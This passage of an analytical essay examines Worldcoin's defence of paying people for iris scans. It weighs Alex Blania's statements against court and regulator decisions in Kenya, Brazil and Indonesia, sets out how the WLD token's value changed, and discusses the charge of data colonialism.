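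He was more candid in August 2023 on Unchained, where he argued that there was nothing fundamentally bad about "free money". He thought it unfair to blame him when people did not understand cryptocurrency, and unrealistic to expect billions of users to understand Worldcoin. He has a point, as hardly anyone who logs in with a Google account could explain how that works. But informed consent requires less than he implied. Maina needed to know what the Orb took, what the company would do with it and what might go wrong, not how zero-knowledge proofs work. The company could have explained this in a page of plain Kiswahili. Meyer described the actual consent form and privacy notice as very long.

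By May 2024 Blania regretted part of the launch. He told the Buenos Aires Times that the company should have gone to each country beforehand to meet the media, the government, regulators and citizens. He said nobody had expected so many people so quickly. In 2025 he added that he and his chief lawyer had faced the regulators practically alone, and he graded the company's operations "B to C".

The concession goes further than his earlier remark about unclear communication, and it is hard to reconcile with his assurance to the Kenyan committee, quoted by Biometric Update, that the company had always tried to operate "honestly, compliantly, and above all, transparently". Surprise explains the crowds, but it does not explain the lack of preparation, because Worldcoin already knew whom to meet. More than a year before the launch, it had told BuzzFeed News that it would soon engage with Kenya's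 data commission. At a 2025 conference of the privacy association IAPP, Blania urged technology companies to work closely with regulators.

### Blania on shared wealth

The most ambitious part of Blania's defence is about who will profit from AI. In the 2024 interview he said one of the main reasons for founding the project was the question of how AI's gains could reach the whole world instead of making a few companies in San Francisco even bigger. He said a universal basic income might become necessary in the coming decades. Another possibility was to give everyone access to computing power, which might become "as critical as water" because people would need it to earn a living. Meanwhile, everyone who signed up would own part of a new currency. "There is no trick," he said, and the company was "not seeking anything in return".

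He had described the business differently two years earlier. BuzzFeed News reported in 2022 that the company planned to make money mainly from the rising price of its token. Blania said that giving a token to as many people as possible makes it more useful and raises its price. He also did not rule out charging for identity checks. Both accounts can be true if "anything" means money or data for sale. But each new user was worth something to those who already held many tokens, so in that sense the company did want people to give something in return, by becoming users.

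Blania told Bankless that users were to receive about 75 per cent of all WLD. Worldcrunch (2024), citing the project's press office, reports that investors hold the other 25 per cent, which presumably includes the staff's share. During the field tests, the share set aside for staff and investors was 20 per cent.

The value of a user's share has depended heavily on when they sold. At the end of July 2023, a new recruit in Kenya had 26 WLD worth $59, about $2.27 each. Someone who had signed up in 2021 had $132 worth, about 58 WLD at that price. On 5 November 2026, one WLD cost $0.3397, according to EconoTimes' *Worldcoin (WLD) Down 10.94% Over 24 Hours in Latest Market Data*.

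| Kenyan recruit | Tokens | Value, July 2023 | Value, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed up in 2021 | about 58 | $132 | about $20 |
| Signed up at the launch | 26 | $59 | about $9 |

Both holdings lost 85 per cent of their value, and the earlier recruit is back at the $20 that Worldcoin first promised. The example leaves out any tokens they claimed later, as well as WLD's peak in March 2024. Oramas (2025) reported in *Worldcoin Launches in the US, Offering Free Crypto for Eyeball Scans* that by May 2025 WLD had fallen more than 90 per cent from that peak, to about $1, so the peak must have been around $10 or more. A launch recruit who sold at the peak would have made over $250, but those who needed the money at once, as Maina did, could not wait for it.

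The sums are also small for a plan to share the wealth of AI. In July 2025 Bankless valued all WLD, including tokens not yet in circulation, at $10 billion. The users' 75 per cent would be worth $7.5 billion, less than a dollar for each of the world's 8 billion people. For that share to reach $1,000 per person, all the tokens together would have to be worth more than $10 trillion. Blania would answer that the price will rise as the network grows. But in the first two years after the launch, the number of verified users grew from about 2 million to 14 million while the token lost more than half its value.

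Owning WLD also does not give someone a stake in the AI industry. The token is not a share in OpenAI or Tools for Humanity, so holders do not automatically receive any of their profits. AI profits would reach holders only if someone put them into the currency or paid them out through the network.

No AI-funded basic income exists. The nearest thing to one is the regular grant of free WLD, but the project created these tokens itself, and people have to accept a scan to get them. In the week that Kenya suspended the project, Ricardo Macieira, a manager at Tools for Humanity, said he did not think the company would generate a basic income, but it would be happy to build the infrastructure for governments or others to do so. Meyer doubted that governments would want to run their welfare payments through a foreign company's system.

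Blania's more recent case for the project relies less on income. Society Speaks' *Alex Blania sur la Preuve de l'humain* (2026) describes an interview with Ben Horowitz, whose firm is one of the project's main investors, in which World appears as a "proof-of-human layer for the AI era" for social networks, dating apps and video calls. If those services come to depend on World ID, the people who signed up for $59 will have a useful credential regardless of the token's price.

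## Courts and regulators on paid consent, 2025 and 2026

World ID can only become useful if regulators let the project keep scanning people, and in 2025 several objected to how it recruited them. The most detailed decision is the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others*. On 5 May 2025, Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled that Worldcoin had collected Kenyans' biometric data unlawfully and that people who agreed in return for tokens had not validly consented.

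Five Kenyan organisations brought the case: the Law Society of Kenya, the Kenya Human Rights Commission, the International Commission of Jurists, the African Center for Open Governance and the Katiba Institute, which works on constitutional rights. They sued the American and German arms of Tools for Humanity, the Worldcoin Foundation, World Assets and Platinum De Plus, a Kenyan firm that recruited for the project. They also named four public bodies, including the data commissioner, who then backed most of the organisations' case.

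### The letters before the launch

The commissioner's office told the court that it had learned of the scans in March 2022 and had written to the company on 19 April to ask for its legal grounds. On 17 June the company sent an impact assessment, which Kenyan law requires before any data processing that puts people at high risk. The office found it unclear on several points, including whether people had validly agreed to have their data sent abroad. On 23 June it told the company to restrict its processing.

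The company stopped Orb sign-ups but kept the app running because it considered a 60-day delay disproportionate. On 14 September, its lawyers announced that the company would resume processing Kenyans' data. The commissioner's office issued a registration certificate to the German company the next day.

Aburili called the lawyers' e-mail "utter defiance". In her account, the restriction ran until 60 days had passed or the company had given a lawful basis. On that wording it had lapsed by 14 September, when 83 days had passed. But an earlier ruling, the High Court of Kenya's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation (Worldcoin)* (2024), quotes the instruction as including the words "whichever is later". With those words the restriction still stood, because the office never accepted the company's legal grounds. The 2023 launch is easier to judge, because the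 companies held it eight weeks after the commissioner told them both, on 30 May, to stop collecting sensitive data immediately.

Justice Kanyi Kimondo, who gave the 2024 ruling, also criticised the office. He wrote that it had issued the certificate without proper checks and later cancelled it as "a poor stratagem to cover-up the negligence". A company with a certificate had some reason to think it was allowed to operate, at least until the letter of May 2023.

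### Breaches that had nothing to do with money

Thomas Scott, the chief legal officer of Tools for Humanity, said in the company's main sworn statement that taking part was voluntary and informed, that the company had submitted an impact assessment and later updated it, and that the Orb needed no approval as communications equipment. He also denied that anyone had exchanged state-issued money for personal data. This is literally true, since Worldcoin paid in tokens, but buyers in the Nairobi queues were giving people shillings for those tokens on the spot.

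Aburili found against the company on each of these points. The project had started collecting data before any of its companies registered. Both arms of Tools for Humanity had certificates by the launch, but the foundation, World Assets and Platinum De Plus did not. She wrote that the companies had failed to carry out an impact assessment. That is too strong, because the commissioner's office had received one and thought it inadequate. Her order covers both a missing assessment and an inadequate one. She also found no evidence that the companies had met the conditions for sending the data abroad. According to a letter from Scott that Kimondo cites, the iris codes were in the United States and the images in Italy or South Africa.

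All of this would have been unlawful even if nobody had received a token. Part of her ruling on consent did not depend on payment either. The commissioner's office pointed out that the company's form combined several uses in one agreement, including comparing iris codes, training AI models and training staff, so people could not accept some and refuse others. Government investigators also reported that some recruiters had installed the app on people's phones and accepted the terms for them, which is not consent whether or not the person is paid.

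Two years after the field tests, the recruiters too still had an incomplete idea of what happened to the scans. Kelvin Olende of Sense Marketing, another Kenyan agency that supplied recruiters, said under oath that he understood the Orb to store no data and to delete every scan after the check. This was wrong for anyone who had chosen to have their data stored.

### "Desperate and poor Kenyans"

Aburili's reasoning about the payment starts from the Data Protection Act, under which consent must be express, unequivocal, free, specific and informed. She then argues as follows:

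1. Offering tokens for data raises the question of whether people agreed freely.
2. The tokens "could be seen as an irresistible incentive", especially by vulnerable people who do not know their privacy rights.
3. People might therefore feel that they have to agree in order to get the reward, so their consent was not free.
4. Even people who understood the offer might not have grasped the long-term risks, and there was no evidence that Worldcoin had dealt with those risks adequately.
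5. The tokens were therefore an attempt to get round the spirit of the law by "luring desperate and poor Kenyans".

The third step is the weak one, because it moves from what people might have felt to what they did feel. This was a judicial review, in which a court examines whether someone acted lawfully, and the evidence was written statements from company officers, agencies and officials. The applicants had not been scanned, and the judgment relies on no testimony from anyone who had. It also gives no figures on the income of those who signed up. The word "desperate" fits what Maina and others told reporters in 2023, but the court did not establish how many people the word described.

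The Act puts the burden of proving valid consent on whoever collects the data, as CIPIT notes, so Worldcoin had to show that people had understood and chosen freely. It could have brought evidence from satisfied users. The judgment is therefore good authority that Worldcoin failed to prove consent, but much weaker evidence of what its several hundred thousand users thought.

It is also unclear whether Aburili objected to payment itself. She wrote that incentives without adequate transparency could compromise consent, which suggests that a company could pay people if it explained the risks properly. But her order rules out any consent that Worldcoin obtains by offering its cryptocurrency. Nation took this as a general rejection of "paid consent". That reads too much into the order, which does not mention cash or vouchers, and she did not discuss ordinary deals such as loyalty cards, which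 give shoppers discounts in exchange for personal data.

Amnesty International Kenya's *Statement on the High Court Ruling Declaring Worldcoin’s Operations Illegal in Kenya* (2025) welcomed the judgment as confirming its concerns about "exploitative practices". The applicants had argued that Worldcoin exploited people's vulnerability and violated their dignity. Aburili's remark about luring the poor resembles that argument, but the breach she specified was of the right to privacy. She did not consider whether the price was fair or who profited from the scans.

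### The deletion

Aburili quashed Worldcoin's decision to collect the data and gave the companies seven days to destroy it under the commissioner's supervision. Worldcoin may scan Kenyans again if it carries out an adequate impact assessment, registers the remaining companies and stops using its token to obtain consent. Nobody received compensation, and each side paid its own costs.

The number of people affected is a little uncertain. By Worldcoin's own count from September 2023, reported in Citizen Digital's *Kenya drops probe into Worldcoin after 2023 suspension*, more than 635,000 Kenyans had downloaded the app, but 345,000 of them had not yet verified themselves at an Orb. That leaves about 290,000 who had, somewhat fewer than the 350,000 usually reported.

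Biometric Update's *Kenyan MPs want proof of biometric data deletion claim by World* reports that the company responded to the order by swearing that it had already deleted all the Kenyan data in 2023. But in August 2023 a judge had forbidden it to lose or alter the data while the commissioner's case was pending. In that case Scott swore that there was no risk of deletion, and in January 2024 Kimondo ordered the company to preserve everything. Members of parliament asked for proof of the deletion. Nation reported that officials then travelled to Germany and had supervised the data's destruction by November 2025, which would have been unnecessary if the company had already deleted it all. I have seen no explanation that fits both accounts.

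In January 2026 the commissioner's office publicly confirmed that the company had deleted all biometric data collected from Kenyans, as Kagonye (2026) reported in *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*. The notice, as he quotes it, does not define deletion. The definition matters because in 2024 the foundation had used the word for splitting iris codes into encrypted shares that could still be used to recognise an eye. The order also did not cover the software that Worldcoin had trained on pictures from its field tests, so the company kept what it had learned from them.

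In a letter of 14 June 2024, Kenya's criminal investigators told the company's lawyers that the director of public prosecutions had closed the file on an earlier criminal inquiry. They also advised Worldcoin to register, obtain licences and vet its contractors. Scott thanked the investigators for a "fair investigation" and said that sign-ups would resume soon, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Worldcoin to resume Kenya operations after police drop investigation*. The decision to close the file is consistent with the judgment, since a company can break data protection law without giving prosecutors a criminal case. In late 2025 Nation described the court case as closed, mentioned no appeal and reported that the project was still suspended.

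Blania played a small part in the public response to these rulings. Most of the replies came from Scott and unsigned company statements. Kagonye's article quotes Blania on the project's honesty and transparency, but the quotation is from his testimony of September 2023, twenty months before the judgment.

### Brazil bans the payment and allows the scan

In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Tools for Humanity to stop offering compensation for iris scans (Free Malaysia Today, *Brazil bans Sam Altman’s Tools for Humanity from paying for iris scans*, 2025). People in Brazil could still have their irises scanned for a World ID, but the company could not compensate them for it.

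*Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD* (2025), a written opinion by ANPD director Arthur Sabbat, sets out the reasoning. Payment can be the main or only reason someone agrees to a scan, so that they give little thought to its risks or purpose. This effect is stronger the more a person needs money. Iris data calls for a higher standard than ordinary data, and the person cannot undo the processing. Sabbat added that the scanning sites were concentrated in outlying districts with many low-income passers-by, and that media coverage had advertised the scan as a way to earn money.

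This argument is better than Aburili's because it explains why the same $50 can put one person under pressure while another remains free to refuse, and why an iris differs from a shopping history. But the ANPD acted as a precaution, on a preliminary view of the risk, before finishing its investigation. It had not shown how many Brazilians agreed because they needed the money, and its ban applied to rich and poor alike.

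The company appealed the decision on 27 January, which put the ban on hold until the ANPD's board rejected the appeal on 10 February. In March it proposed to base the processing on a legal ground other than consent, so that it could pay people again. The board refused. The proposal fits poorly with Blania's defence that people choose freely, because the company offered to stop relying on consent as its legal basis when payment threatened the validity of that choice.

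In May it proposed a referral scheme. People would receive nothing for their own scan, but after 24 hours they could invite friends and earn WLD for each one who went to an Orb. The ANPD's own inspectors thought this acceptable because it broke the direct link between a person's scan and a reward. Sabbat disagreed, arguing that the scheme changed the form of the interference but not its substance, because people would still be paid only when someone new gave up biometric data. Newcomers would also have to be scanned before they could earn from referrals. The board upheld the ban on 6 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Board of Directors of the National Data Protection Authority upheld order*.

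By then the company had stopped operating in Brazil, although it was allowed to scan people without paying them. This fits Blania's statement to Bankless the same summer that more than half of users came for the incentives.

### "Absolutely no exchange"

The project publicly denied that it had ever paid for scans. Biometric Update's *World rebukes coverage of Brazil’s ban on offering crypto for biometrics* quotes its statement that verifying a World ID involved "absolutely no exchange of money or tokens". The project blamed a misinformation campaign on social media.

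The project can reasonably say that it does not buy iris pictures, because it no longer keeps them. On this view, the tokens are a share in the network that every verified human may claim, and the scan only prevents anyone from claiming twice.

The distinction makes no difference to the person in the queue, who gets no tokens without a scan. In its May 2025 letter to the ANPD, the company referred to the WLD normally available to anyone in the world who verifies a World ID. Biometric Update called the argument semantic and noted that the project was then advertising "access to additional WLD tokens" for people who added a passport. The denial is also hard to reconcile with the company's admission in Kenya that it gave people tokens they could sell.

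### Indonesia and the charge of data colonialism

On 4 May 2025, the day before the Kenyan judgment, Indonesia's communications ministry suspended Worldcoin after long queues formed in Bekasi and Depok, two cities near Jakarta. *Academic Warns of 'Data Colonialism' Risk Behind Worldcoin's Retina Scans* (Dhanya, 2025) put the reward at 300,000 to 800,000 rupiah, very roughly $20 to $50. Tools for Humanity said it had paused voluntarily while it waited for clarity about its licence.

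The case seems to have been about registration. The ministry said that Worldcoin had collected data in Indonesia since 2021 but that its operator had registered only in 2025. In June the ministry ordered the project to stop collecting data and delete what it had. Neither the statement nor the order was a ruling that payment makes consent invalid, although the offer of cash drew the crowds that attracted the ministry's attention.

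Derry Wijaya, who coordinates the data science programme at Monash University Indonesia, made the broader accusation. Technology companies collect data in developing countries, Wijaya said, and use it to train AI systems that serve mainly developed ones. (Wijaya spoke of retinas, at the back of the eye, but the Orb photographs irises.)

This describes the field tests well, since the villagers of Gunungguruh supplied pictures for software that the company then used everywhere. It fits the queues of 2025 less well, because by then the Orb no longer kept pictures by default. Someone scanned in Bekasi mainly added another verified human to the project's network, which made it more attractive to services that might pay for it. That may still be an unequal exchange, but critics need to base their case on the value of the network rather than on training data.

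Regulators in richer places have objected too. Sabbat's opinion mentions investigations by the authorities of France, Britain, Portugal, South Korea and Bavaria, which took different approaches but shared serious concerns. Payment became the central issue particularly in Brazil. The project's legal trouble therefore does not come only from countries it treated as easy places to operate, and weak law cannot fully explain where it went.

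### Who pays for proof of being human

Published figures for the project's size are hard to reconcile. Worldcoin claimed 5.7 million users in more than 160 countries in June 2024. In early 2025 Biometric Update reported 10 million sign-ups in one article and more than 23 million World IDs in another. The larger figure is very unlikely to count only people with an iris scan, since Blania put that number at about 14 million in July. Most sign-ups had reportedly come from Europe, India and Africa, and uptake had been strong in lower-income economies.

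The project's customers are increasingly in richer countries. In October 2026, after layoffs in June, it released products for banks and for the video-call service Zoom. Firms in richer countries can now buy services from a system that people in poorer countries helped to build and test. Nora Mbagathi, the director of the Katiba Institute, had said after the Kenyan deletion that Africans "are considered an extractable data source". Her criticism applies more clearly to this business than it did to a token for everyone.

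Selling to a bank is not in itself extraction. If an American bank pays to check that its American customers are human, it relies on their scans, not on those of Kenyans, whose data the company says it has deleted. The company owes the early testers for their part in developing the software and for the numbers that made the project look credible to investors and customers. A bank's fees help a user in Nairobi only if the company passes some of them on or if demand for the service raises the token's price.

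Scanning Americans weakens one part of the charge of colonialism, because the project no longer asks people in poor countries for something it avoids asking for at home. Since the spring of 2025 it has offered Orbs and tokens in the United States, where people have lawyers, regulators and a press that can push back. But Americans joined after the project had stopped keeping pictures by default and had split up the iris codes. The Indonesians and Kenyans scanned in 2021 gave their pictures to an unfinished system under terms written in English. An American who declines a scan also gives up, on average, a smaller share of a week's income, which by the ANPD's reasoning makes the decision freer.
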